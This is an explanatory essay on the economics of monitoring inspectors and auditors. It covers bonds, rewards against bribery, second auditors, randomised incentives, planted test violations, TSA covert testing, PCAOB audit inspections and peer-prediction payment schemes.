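Rare losses are hard to learn from even if the monitor is rich. A firm that is responsible for only this chemical works and never inspects it has a 98% chance of going 20 years without an accident. Spreading the risk across many works helps less than it does for a bank. A firm responsible for 100 such works has a 37% chance of going ten years without an accident if it never inspects them and a 61% chance if it inspects them properly, so a decade of results is weak evidence of whether it is doing its job.

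### Bonds and high wages

When the delegating party cannot pass the actual loss on to the monitor, it can set its own penalty. A *bond* is money or future income that the monitor loses if someone finds that it has failed. The classic analysis is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974).

Suppose a factory offers an inspector a bribe of b to conceal a violation. There is a probability p that someone later discovers the concealment, and the inspector then loses a bond of B. Taking the bribe brings in b and costs pB on average. The inspector does better by refusing if

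pB > b, or equivalently B > b / p.

A bribe of $10,000 and a 5% chance of detection therefore require a bond of more than $200,000.

| Chance of detection | Bond needed to deter a $10,000 bribe |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 |
| 20% | $50,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 |
| 1% | $1 million |
| 0% | No bond is large enough |

Few inspectors could deposit $200,000, but a well-paid job can serve the same purpose. Suppose the regulator pays inspectors $10,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses anyone it catches. An inspector who is 20 years from retirement would lose $200,000 if dismissed (ignoring interest). With ten years left, the loss is $100,000, which deters bribes only up to $5,000, and with one year left it deters bribes only up to $500. A pension that inspectors forfeit on dismissal solves this, since the whole sum stays at risk until they retire.

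High wages are expensive, but Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer could recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. If an inspector pays $200,000 to get the job and receives $200,000 extra over an honest career, both the inspector and the regulator break even. But the fee is another form of bond, so the inspector must again have $200,000 or find someone willing to lend it. A large inspection company can more easily put up that much.

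Bonds can deter shirking as well as bribery, but the bond needed to deter shirking depends on how common violations are. The food factory from earlier commits a violation in 20% of periods. An inspection firm saves $300 by skipping a visit, and a diligent inspector catches 80% of violations. If 5% of missed violations later come to light, an idle firm loses its bond after 1% of scheduled visits (0.20 × 0.05) and a diligent one after 0.2% (0.04 × 0.05). Skipping the visit raises the chance of losing the bond by 0.8 percentage points, so the bond must exceed 300 / 0.008 = $37,500. If the factory violated the rules in only one period in a thousand, the bond would have to exceed $7.5 million.

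The diligent firm in this example loses an average of $75 per visit for violations it honestly missed. Its fee has to cover this loss, or careful firms will leave the market. The regulator could instead take the bond only when it proves negligence, but someone would have to establish whether the inspector had opened the cold store.

A regulator that keeps forfeited bonds also has a reason to find fault. *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information* (Khalil, Lawarree and Scott, 2013) analyses a similar problem, in which the delegating party penalises the monitored party on evidence that nobody else can verify. One solution, which economists call "burning money", is for the delegating party to give the penalty away, for instance to a charity, so that it gains nothing from a false accusation. A regulator could do the same with its monitors' bonds.

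Under the condition pB > b, a large bond is a poor substitute for some means of detection. Doubling the chance of detection halves the necessary bond, and the delegating party can often raise that chance, for example by planting violations for the monitor to find.

### Outbidding the bribe

So far the bribe has been a fixed $10,000, but its size depends on how much the monitored party has to lose. Tirole treats the monitor and the monitored party as a coalition that can share any gain from deceiving the delegating party. They will conceal a violation if doing so gives them a higher combined income than reporting it. The bribe doesn't affect their combined income because it only moves money between them.

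Suppose a report costs the factory a fine of F and earns the inspector a reward of R. Together they gain R − F, which is a loss if the fine is larger than the reward. If they conceal the violation, they lose the inspector's bond with probability p, an average loss of pB. Reporting leaves them at least as well off if

R + pB ≥ F.

If nobody can ever detect the concealment, p is zero and the reward must be at least as large as the fine, so a $50,000 fine requires a reward of at least $50,000. Unlike a bond, a reward can still work without detection. Khalil and colleagues describe such rewards as the standard remedy for bribery and point out that the delegating party never keeps the penalty.

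Paying the reward is harder when the punishment is not a fine. If a report would close a plant worth $2 million to its owner, the owner would pay up to $2 million to prevent the report, but the closure would raise no money for the inspector's reward. Similarly, in the model by Khalil and colleagues, non-monetary penalties are ineffective against collusion because the monitor cares only about money.

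Large rewards need not cost the delegating party much. If they keep factories from buying the monitor's silence, factories have less reason to break the rules, and the delegating party seldom has to pay the rewards. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows, in a model related to Tirole's, that possible collusion adds nothing to the delegating party's costs if the monitor's report is "hard" information. Hard information is evidence that the monitor can hide but cannot invent, such as a sealed sample that a second laboratory can test.

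If the inspector can invent evidence, a $50,000 reward gives them a reason to accuse innocent factories. Suppose a false accusation also comes to light with probability p and costs the inspector the bond. Inventing a violation is then unprofitable on average if R ≤ pB. Together with R + pB ≥ F, this gives pB ≥ F / 2. With a $50,000 fine and a 5% chance of detection, the inspector needs a bond of $500,000 and a reward of $25,000. Without a reward, the bond would have to be $1 million. A reward can therefore halve the bond, but some chance of detection is still necessary. Gujarat's accuracy bonus reduced the temptation to invent violations by rewarding readings that matched a backcheck, whether they were good or bad for the plant.

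Another drawback of paying for each violation found is that a monitor reduces its own income when it deters violations. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) analyse this problem in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*. Suppose 100 factories would violate the rules if nobody checked, and each percentage point added to the chance of detection deters one of them. At a 50% chance, 50 factories violate and the monitor catches 25. At 80%, 20 violate and it catches 16. The delegating party would usually prefer the second result, but a monitor paid only for detections will not raise the chance of detection above 50%.

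Honest mistakes by the monitor also limit how well rewards work. In the model by Khalil and colleagues, a contractor may claim that an easy job is hard to excuse low output, and the monitor gathers imperfect evidence about whether the claim is true. Wrong evidence can lead to a penalty for an honest contractor, who will demand higher pay in advance to cover that risk. The delegating party could normally fund the higher pay from the penalties it collects, but here the penalties go to the monitor. When hard and easy jobs are equally common, evidence gathered after the job is worth using only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If 80% of jobs are hard, it must be right more than 83% of the time, because more contractors are telling the truth when they say the job is hard and could be penalised by mistake.

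### Sending a second auditor

A company's own auditors are cheap and familiar with its business, but they work alongside the managers they audit. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) assumes that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with managers, while external auditors charge for their work but do not collude. Shareholders with access to both can use the external auditor to deter the internal one from colluding.

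The food factory shows how this might work. Suppose that after a clean report, the regulator sends an external auditor with probability x, and this auditor always finds any violation. If the inspector and the factory have concealed one, the factory then pays the fine F after all and the inspector loses the bond B. Their combined expected loss from concealment is x(F + B), compared with F if the inspector reports the violation. With no reward for reporting, concealment does not pay if

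B ≥ F × (1 − x) / x.

| Share of clean reports checked | Bond needed with a $50,000 fine |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950,000 |
| 10% | $450,000 |
| 25% | $150,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 |

If an external audit costs $4,000, auditing a quarter of clean reports adds an average of $1,000 to the cost of each clean report and reduces the bond to an amount that many inspection firms could afford. The audits also make an inspection firm's silence less valuable to the factory, which lowers the required bond a little further than detection alone would.

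All of this assumes that nobody can bribe the external auditor. Otherwise, the auditor is another corruptible monitor in Strulovici's chain. An outsider who visits rarely and unpredictably is at least harder to corrupt. Tirole argues that long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, and suggests this as a reason organisations use consulting firms and governments move civil servants between posts.

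Kofman and Lawarree find that auditors are worth using only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high. Even a perfectly honest auditor has little effect on a manager who would lose nothing from a bad report.

### Keeping the monitor's incentives secret

In the schemes above, the factory can work out how large a bribe the inspector would need to stay silent. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) show that the delegating party can sometimes save a great deal by keeping that amount secret and varying it at random.

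Suppose a violation is worth $10,000 to a factory, the fine is $20,000, and there is a 5% chance that someone discovers a concealed violation and dismisses the inspector. Under a uniform scheme, every inspector must have $200,000 at stake, such as future wages. Each will then refuse any bribe below the expected loss of $10,000, and a bribe that large wipes out the factory's gain.

Suppose the regulator secretly gives half its inspectors $200,000 at stake and the other half nothing. A factory that has broken the rules can offer a token bribe, which half the inspectors accept while the rest report the factory. Its average fine is then $10,000, equal to its gain from the violation. It can instead offer slightly more than $10,000, which every inspector accepts, but that also uses up the gain. The factory makes no profit either way, and the average amount at stake has fallen from $200,000 to $100,000.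 The cheapest mix in the model still leaves half the inspectors with nothing at stake but spreads the others between zero and $200,000, which lowers the average to about $61,000.

The regulator saves a large share only if the fine is well above the gain. Under the simple half-and-half scheme, the share saved is one minus the ratio of the gain to the fine. If the fine were only $11,000, the regulator would save 9%.

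An inspector with a lot at stake might tell a factory so to demand a larger bribe. But inspectors with nothing at stake would make the same claim, so factories have little reason to believe it unless they can see a contract. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest that regulators vary how closely they check their inspectors instead of how much they pay them. An inspector is unlikely to have a contract that mentions scrutiny, and extra checks do little harm to an honest inspector, whereas unequal pay for the same work may seem unfair. The regulator must also resist giving every inspector weak incentives once factories believe that incentives vary, and fixing the total budget first helps with that.

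Ortner and Chassang give the example of Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could not tell the officers from ordinary inspectors. The arrests fit the model but do not test it, because contractors who had never heard of the operation would have offered bribes too.

Randomising inspectors' incentives can also increase bribery. Inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, so factories already have to guess who will accept. Suppose a factory offers $10,000 and every inspector expects to lose $5,000 by accepting. The net gain is $5,000, and suppose only 10% of inspectors would accept for that amount. Randomising changes the expected loss to zero for half the inspectors and $10,000 for the other half. If 60% of the first group accept for a net gain of $10,000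 and nobody in the second group accepts for a net gain of zero, overall acceptance rises from 10% to 30%. If instead half of all inspectors would have accepted for a net gain of $5,000, randomising would have reduced acceptance from 50% to 30%.

Ortner and Chassang show that a regulator can learn from its inspectors' reports without knowing how honest the inspectors are, if their incentives already vary. Factories do not know which incentives their inspector has, so they offer all inspectors similar bribes. The regulator can compare how often inspectors with different incentives report violations and calculate whether a different mix of incentives would have produced more reports about the same factories. If so, a small move towards that mix will reduce violations.

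Comparing total reports before and after a policy change is much less reliable, because the factories also respond to the change. Reports may fall because there are fewer violations or because bribes are larger. Reports can also rise while crime falls. Ortner and Chassang cite a case in India where greater representation of women in local government increased reports of crimes against women while reducing the crimes themselves.

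### When harsher penalties backfire

Governments often raise the fine for violations to improve compliance. But under the condition R + pB ≥ F, if the fine rises tenfold, the sum of the monitor's reward and expected penalty must also rise tenfold, or the monitored party will be able to buy the monitor's silence.

Suppose an inspector earns $10,000 for each report and expects to lose $20,000 by concealing a violation. The inspector will then conceal one only for a bribe of at least $30,000. If the fine is $20,000, the factory would rather pay it than the bribe, so the regulator receives a report. If the fine rises to $500,000, a factory that bargains well pays the inspector slightly over $30,000 instead, and the regulator no longer learns about violations. The violation now costs the factory about $10,000 more, so the higher fine has some deterrent effect, but raising it above $30,000 adds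 no further deterrence.

Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable even if punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free. Tirole concludes more broadly that collusion limits the incentive schemes an organisation can use and encourages it to rely on impersonal rules. Such rules reduce the gain from bribing a supervisor because fewer decisions depend on the supervisor's judgement.

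A monitor who cares about the result may need smaller incentives. If concealing a violation would trouble an inspector as much as losing $15,000, the delegating party can reduce the reward or the expected penalty by $15,000. But caring about the result can also lead a monitor to conceal a violation, as in Sanchez and Urpelainen's treaty model, where the monitor may fear that harsh sanctions will wreck cooperation. Harsh sanctions also raise the amount a violating state would pay for silence. Sanchez and Urpelainen recommend rewarding monitors for revealing violations and acting against collusion, but keeping the sanctions for violations moderate. They contrast this with earlier work on international cooperation, which emphasised strong sanctions and mostly left out the monitor's incentives.

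A delegating party may not know which monitors have such motives. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a mix of honest and dishonest auditors whom the delegating party cannot tell apart. If it offers a reward large enough to stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, it must offer the same reward to the honest ones, who would have reported anyway. Suppose inspectors find 100 violations a year, each with a $50,000 fine, and one inspector in ten is corruptible. Outbidding every bribe costs $5 million a year and secures about ten extra reports, at $500,000 per extra report. Tolerating some collusion may be cheaper, at least until factories learn how to find the corruptible inspectors.

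Recruiting more motivated monitors is another option, and Ortner and Chassang suggest that their method can test whether it would help. If the regulator hires a few inspectors from a new source and they report more violations than their colleagues at similar factories, hiring more from that source should reduce violations. This works only if the additional reports are true, since an inspector with a grudge against the industry would also report more violations.

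### When a good reputation lets skill decay

A monitor's reputation can act as a bond, because a monitor that becomes known for missing violations may lose future work. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2019) shows how this incentive can fail over time even if the monitor starts out skilled. In the paper's model, only a skilled monitor can detect violations, and it earns a reward when it detects one. The monitor may lose its skill unless it keeps investing in it, and nobody, including the monitor, knows for certain whether it still has the skill.

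While the monitor has an excellent reputation, the monitored party does not dare break the rules. That leaves nothing to detect and no rewards to earn, so the monitor stops investing in its skill, which begins to decay. Eventually the monitored party decides that a violation is worth trying. The monitor then starts investing again, but if it still detects nothing, both sides doubt its ability more, and in the end it gives up. The monitor could have deterred violations indefinitely by maintaining its skill, but while its reputation was high, the rewards never justified the investment.

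The monitored party learns about the monitor's skill faster than the delegating party. A factory that commits a violation knows when its inspector has missed it, but a regulator that receives a clean report does not know whether there was a violation to find. Suppose the factory initially thinks there is an 80% chance that its inspector is skilled. A skilled inspector catches a continuing violation in half of all years, and an unskilled one never does. After one year without detection, the factory's estimate that the inspector is skilled falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. After two years it is 50%, and after three it is 33%. Marinovic and Szydlowski describe such violations as experiments that test the monitor.

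One result is that a monitor's investment in its skills can encourage violations. If the monitored party expects the monitor's skill to fade, it has a reason to wait before breaking the rules. If the monitor is keeping its skill up, the monitored party has less to gain by waiting.

Term limits help in the model because a factory gains less from learning that an inspector is ineffective if a new one will soon arrive. They also help prevent bribery, because newly appointed monitors refuse bribes, while long-serving ones that have failed to detect violations begin to accept them. This argument for rotation is separate from the one about repeat business, and it applies even when the monitored party has no say in who is appointed next.

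Having one monitor oversee several parties can reduce violations if the monitor can identify and punish each offender, because each party would prefer to let another take the risk of testing the monitor. If the monitor can only punish the whole group, this arrangement can increase violations, because each offender bears only part of the punishment.

These results depend on the monitor earning rewards only for catching real violations. A delegating party could instead reward the monitor for regularly demonstrating its skill, which would give it a reason to stay in practice during long periods when everyone complies.

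## Testing the monitor with planted violations and repeat inspections

The delegating party can test a monitor by arranging a violation, called a *planted violation*, and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Because the delegating party knows the right answer in advance, it can learn as much from a single planted violation as from years of ordinary reports. In the food factory example, ten clean reports in a row raised the chance that the inspector was idle from 50% to 85%. If the inspector fails to report one planted violation, the chance rises from 50% to 83%, because a diligent inspector would miss only one in five. If the inspector reports it, the chance falls to zero.

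### Paying for the right answer

In a 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Rahman built a contract on this idea. Ann, the restaurant owner, sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to learn which report earns his wage. If Ann never took anything, Bob would know to report "no mismatch" every night and would stop counting.

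The same contract can work for the food factory. Suppose the regulator secretly asks the manager to leave the cold store too warm before a randomly chosen share q of visits. Each visit costs the inspector c. The regulator pays the inspector V for reporting a planted violation, N for a clean report when it planted nothing, and nothing for a wrong report. Assume for now that an inspector who looks always finds the violation, and that the manager breaks the rule only when asked.

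An inspector who looks and tells the truth earns qV + (1 − q)N − c on average. An inspector who stays at home and always reports "clean" earns (1 − q)N, and one who stays at home and always reports a violation earns qV. Looking pays at least as well as either kind of guessing if

V ≥ c / q and N ≥ c / (1 − q).

| Share of visits with a planted violation | Reward for reporting it, if a visit costs $300 | Reward for a correct clean report |
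|---|---|---|
| 50% | $600 | $600 |
| 10% | $3,000 | $333 |
| 1% | $30,000 | $303 |
| 0.1% | $300,000 | $300 |

The less often the regulator tests an inspector, the larger the reward for each report must be. If the regulator can pay at most $3,000 per report, it has to plant violations before at least 10% of visits. An inspector who sometimes misses violations also needs a larger reward. With violations planted before 10% of visits, an inspector who detects 80% of them needs $3,750 per report instead of $3,000.

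At the minimum rewards in the table, the inspector earns an average of $600 per visit, twice what the visit costs. Rahman points out that adding a constant to every payment leaves the incentives unchanged, so the regulator can also subtract $300 from each one. A wrong answer then costs the inspector $300, and average pay falls to $300, which just covers the cost of the visit. In principle, the only extra expense is the planting.

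Planted violations also allow a much smaller bond. When the regulator relied on missed violations coming to light later, it needed a bond of $37,500 to deter shirking at the food factory, and far more if violations were rare. If it instead plants violations before 5% of visits and takes the bond whenever the inspector misses one, an idle inspector loses the bond after 5% of visits and a diligent one after 1%. A bond of $300 / 0.04 = $7,500 is then enough to stop the inspector from filing clean reports without inspecting, regardless of how rare real violations are.

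An inspector might take a shortcut instead of skipping the inspection entirely. Rahman shows that the delegating party can ignore any shortcut that no possible test would expose. If a shortcut leads to the same reports as a full inspection in every situation, it must catch violations equally well.

### Where the contract breaks down

The regulator has to know whether there was a violation to find, and it may not if the factory also breaks the rule on its own. Suppose the regulator plants violations before 10% of visits and the manager breaks the rule unprompted in 20% of the rest. When the inspector finds a warm cold store, there is only a 36% chance that the regulator planted the violation. If the rewards for the two correct answers were equal, the inspector would earn more on average by reporting "clean" and hiding a real violation. With rewards of $3,000 and $333, the inspector reports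 the violation because doing so earns $1,071 on average, while hiding it earns $214. But the regulator still doesn't pay for genuine findings, so it has to raise the rewards to $3,750 and $417 to make it worthwhile for the inspector to look. Alternatively, it can send someone to confirm unexpected findings and pay the inspector for those too.

The test also has to resemble a real violation. If the regulator always plants the same fault, such as a wedge in the cold store door, an inspector who checks only the door will pass every time. Varying the fault solves this, but some faults are dangerous to create. Rahman notes that an employer who tests the monitor by having a worker stop working loses that work, and suggests having the worker do something that doesn't affect the work instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. A harmless substitute is useful only if the monitor has to carry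 out the full inspection to notice it.

The weakest assumption is that the monitored party will not warn the monitor. Rahman admits that a worker told to shirk could tell the monitor, sparing both of them any effort. He replies that silence is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by breaking it alone. The factory manager has more to gain, because if he warns the inspector of every test, the inspector can stay at home the rest of the time and the manager can leave the cold store broken. The possibility of such deals is the main difference between Rahman's conclusion, in the 2009 version of his paper, that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor" and Strulovici's much more pessimistic one, which assumes that neighbours in a chain can always strike a deal. A regulator that fears such warnings should plant violations without the manager's knowledge, as Ann does when she takes the money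 herself.

A monitor who looks carefully may still take bribes, and a planted violation will not reveal this unless somebody also offers a bribe. Rahman quotes an account of such tests by internal police investigators, who set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to sell them protection, and dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers.

Bob must also be able to trust Ann, because she could avoid paying his wage by lying about whether she took the money. Rahman's contract requires the instructions to be verifiable. Ann could make them so by leaving a sealed note with someone else before Bob starts counting.

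### How many tests are enough

Many programmes use a pass mark instead of paying for each answer. Suppose a regulator plants ten violations and requires the monitor to find nine. A monitor that detects 50% of violations would pass 1% of the time, but one that detects 90% would pass only 74% of the time, so the regulator would fail about a quarter of its good monitors. Lowering the pass mark to eight would pass most of the good monitors that fail at nine, but it would also pass more of the mediocre ones.

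| Planted violations | Pass mark | Monitor that detects 90% passes | Detects 70% | Detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% | 1% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 41 | 98% | 4% | under 0.1% |

A few tests will expose an idle monitor. An inspector who detects 80% of violations misses three in a row less than 1% of the time. Telling a good monitor from a fairly good one takes dozens of tests, and certifying an excellent one takes more. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 95% of violations, the regulator needs to see it find 59 in a row. To be equally confident that it catches at least 99%, the regulator needs to see it find 299 in a row.

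Airport screeners handle enough bags that they can easily be given many tests. An inspector who makes 50 visits a year, with violations planted before 10% of them, gets only five tests. If passing requires detecting all five violations, a monitor that detects 90% of violations passes 59% of the time. If each test costs $20,000 and the budget covers two, a monitor that misses half of all violations has a 25% chance of detecting both.

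Rare violations are also hard to test for. If the real violation turns up in one visit in 1,000 and the regulator plants it equally often, an inspector who makes 50 visits a year will face a test about once in 20 years. If the regulator plants it in one visit in 100, about ten of every eleven violations that inspectors find will be tests. Frequent tests make bribes riskier to accept, but staff may start to treat a real emergency as a drill.

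The regulator can pool results to learn about a whole inspection company. Forty inspectors with five tests each provide 200 results, enough to estimate the company's average detection rate to within about six percentage points, but one idle inspector among the forty would barely change that average. Paying for each answer partly avoids this problem because the regulator does not need to estimate anyone's detection rate. Even one test in 100 visits gives an inspector a reason to look if the reward is large enough.

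### Covert tests of airport screeners

The best-known planted violations are the weapons and fake bombs that US government testers carry through airport checkpoints. A screener's job is to pay attention, and only the screener knows whether he or she is doing so. According to Rahman, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, uses software to add images of bombs to the X-ray screen and undercover testers who try to smuggle weapons through. The images are cheap enough to use often, but they only test whether the screener is watching the screen. Undercover tests also cover the scanners, the pat-downs and the procedures.

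In 2015 ABC News reported that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests by its parent department, Homeland Security. In one test, the tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the overall result, because screeners who normally caught more than 12% of such items would have had less than a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer out of 70. But the testers had set out to beat the system, so the failure rate does not measure how many ordinary smugglers would get through.

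The agency's acting director lost his job over the disclosure. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the department's inspector general, John Roth, blamed failures in tests at eight airports on technology, human error and TSA procedures. Under a contract like Bob's, screeners would have lost pay for some faults that only their managers could fix.

Two years later, a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that screeners, equipment or procedures had still failed more than half the time, and agreed that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The drop from 96% may reflect some improvement, but it could also reflect easier tests or different airports, and the department classified the details.

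TSA evidently found weaknesses more easily than it fixed them. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth told Congress the 2015 results did not surprise TSA, because its own covert tests had shown much the same thing. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 review by the audit office of Congress, found that TSA had since improved its testing but still needed to base more of its tests on risk and to address the vulnerabilities they revealed. The public version omits the test results. This secrecy protects the checkpoints from smugglers, but it also shields TSA from public scrutiny, because passengers cannot tell whether detection has improved.

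### Inspecting the work again

Some violations are too dangerous to plant, such as a cracked weld in a working reactor or a false profit in a listed company's accounts. In these cases, the delegating party can have someone repeat or review a sample of the monitor's work, as the engineering colleges did with their backchecks in Gujarat.

Repeat inspections usually require a larger sample than planted tests, because most sites will have no violation for the monitor to miss. To find ten violations, the regulator needs about 50 repeat inspections if the factory breaks the rules in 20% of periods, and about 10,000 if it breaks them in one period in 1,000. Comparing measurements takes fewer inspections, since even a reading within the limit may differ from the monitor's figure.

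The second inspector can also examine the monitor's records for evidence that it did the work. Suppose an inspection firm fakes 5% of its visits and a reviewer can recognise a faked file. A random sample of 12 files has a 46% chance of including at least one fake, and a sample of 64 has a 96% chance. This check works even if no factory broke the rules, but a well-invented file may fool a reviewer who sees nothing else.

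The monitor must not know which jobs will be checked until it has finished them, or it will do only those jobs properly. The second inspector also has to arrive before conditions change. An inspection ten days later can still check a factory's typical pollution, but not the temperature of a cold store. Audit files stay unchanged for much longer, so reviewers can choose which ones to check months after the auditor has signed.

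Somebody also has to check the second inspector. The regulator can do this by planting files whose faults it already knows. Rahman gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where employers mix images of known quality into the ones they pay people to check. No one above the regulator can plant tests for it, so the public has to judge it by what it publishes.

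### The US audit oversight board

Some proposals for supervising AI auditors take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Investors rely on audit firms to check companies' accounts, and the board checks the audit firms. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board.

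The board's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025 and found 23% deficient, down from 38% the year before.

| Type of audit firm | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
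|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms (including the Big Four) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's own books, so they can often conclude only that the auditor did too little. The company's accounts may be right despite a deficient audit, or wrong despite a good audit file.

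The percentages do not describe all of a firm's audits either. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 mainly for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Inspectors found three of the 64 audits (5%) deficient, all among those chosen for risk. The board warns that its sample is not representative and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. Even if all 64 had been chosen at random, three deficient audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 13%.

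### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters, then 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The board inspected these firms every year, so inspection alone does not explain why the rate doubled and then fell by more than two-thirds. The rate also cannot confirm the common view that inspections have improved audits over the past two decades, because it depends on the inspectors' strictness as well as the quality of the audits, and it covers no comparable uninspected firms.

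CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the latest fall is probably due more to the PCAOB than to the auditors. By the post's calculation, if nothing had changed, the Big Four would show a fall this large by chance about once in 14,000 times. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, the PCAOB can then remove findings, and the law keeps the whole exchange confidential. In 2025 all four firms' reports carried the same date, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which might mean that some firms had won changes. The post acknowledges that this is speculation.

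Some of the evidence favours the auditors. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Thomson Reuters reported that preliminary findings for 2025 showed further improvement at the six largest firms before the board's new leadership took office. Deficiency rates also fell steeply at smaller US firms with much less political influence. At Deloitte, at least, inspectors selected the same numbers of high-risk and random audits in both years, although they may have picked easier audits within each group.

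Results from other regulators give the auditors less support. CPAB (2026), Canada's audit regulator, found significant problems in 23% of files in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. If new technology had transformed auditing everywhere, these figures should have fallen too. The improvement may be real but confined mostly to US firms, or the US inspector may have become more lenient. The board could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the number of findings it dropped between draft and final reports. A count of how many companies later had to correct accounts that inspectors had passed would also help.

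In 2025, the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. It cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its members' pay by about half (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and a strategy running to 2030 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). The SEC replaced most of the board in January 2026 and appointed as chairman Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner who had spent 40 years at the firm. His background gives him expertise, but EY is one of the largest firms the board inspects.

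Enforcement has declined as well, which matters because inspections deter bad work only if the firms caught doing it lose money, clients or their licence. The board and the SEC together began 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The board brought 84% of its 2025 actions before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July.

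Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that on 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the standard on which he plans to base this approach. He objects that the board draws conclusions about a whole firm from "a non-statistical sample of audits" (quoted in CFO Brew). The objection is sound, but the board could also meet it by choosing more audits at random. A good system of quality control can improve thousands of audits that inspectors never open, but somebody still has to verify the firm's description of its controls, and inspectors can find out whether staff follow them only by opening the audit files.

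## Comparing independent reports when the truth is never seen

With planted violations and repeat inspections, the delegating party compares a monitor's report with an answer it already knows or trusts. When no such answer is available, as with carbon offsets or waste dumped at sea, it can still appoint two monitors and compare their reports. In this case it trusts neither monitor, whereas Kofman and Lawarree's external auditor was incorruptible.

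### Paying for a good prediction

Paying both monitors when their reports agree can discourage honest reports, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to hide the problem.

The same can happen at the food factory. Suppose it violates the rules in 20% of periods, and each of two diligent inspectors has an independent 40% chance of finding a violation when there is one. An inspector who finds one knows there is a 40% chance that the other did too, so reporting "clean" is more likely to match the other's report.

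Miller and colleagues' solution, *peer prediction*, pays each monitor according to how well its report predicts another monitor's report. Before either inspector reports, each has an 8% chance of finding a violation. If one finds a violation, the chance that the other will too rises to 40%, and if one finds nothing, it falls to about 5%. The regulator converts each report into the matching forecast, so the inspectors only have to report what they saw. It then pays for the forecast using a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating what they believe.

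With two inspectors and two possible reports, a simple payment table has the same effect. It shows what an inspector earns:

| | The other reports "violation" | The other reports "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports "violation" | $11,000 | $0 |
| Inspector reports "clean" | $0 | $1,000 |

If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who has found a violation earns $4,400 on average by reporting it and $600 by hiding it. One who has found nothing earns $948 by saying so and $574 by inventing a violation.

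These payments also cover the $300 cost of a visit. Two honest inspectors both find a violation 3.2% of the time and both find nothing 87.2% of the time, so each earns 0.032 × $11,000 + 0.872 × $1,000 − $300 = $924 on average. An inspector who stays at home while the other works honestly earns an average of $920 by always reporting "clean" and $880 by always reporting a violation. Neither inspector gains by being the only one to stop working honestly, so honest work is an equilibrium.

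Unfortunately, staying at home is an equilibrium too. If both inspectors always report "clean" without looking, each earns $1,000, which is $76 more than for honest work. An inspector who started working honestly alone would pay for the visits and earn nothing for any violation found. (Always reporting a violation would pay both of them $11,000, although the regulator might wonder about a factory that fails every inspection.)

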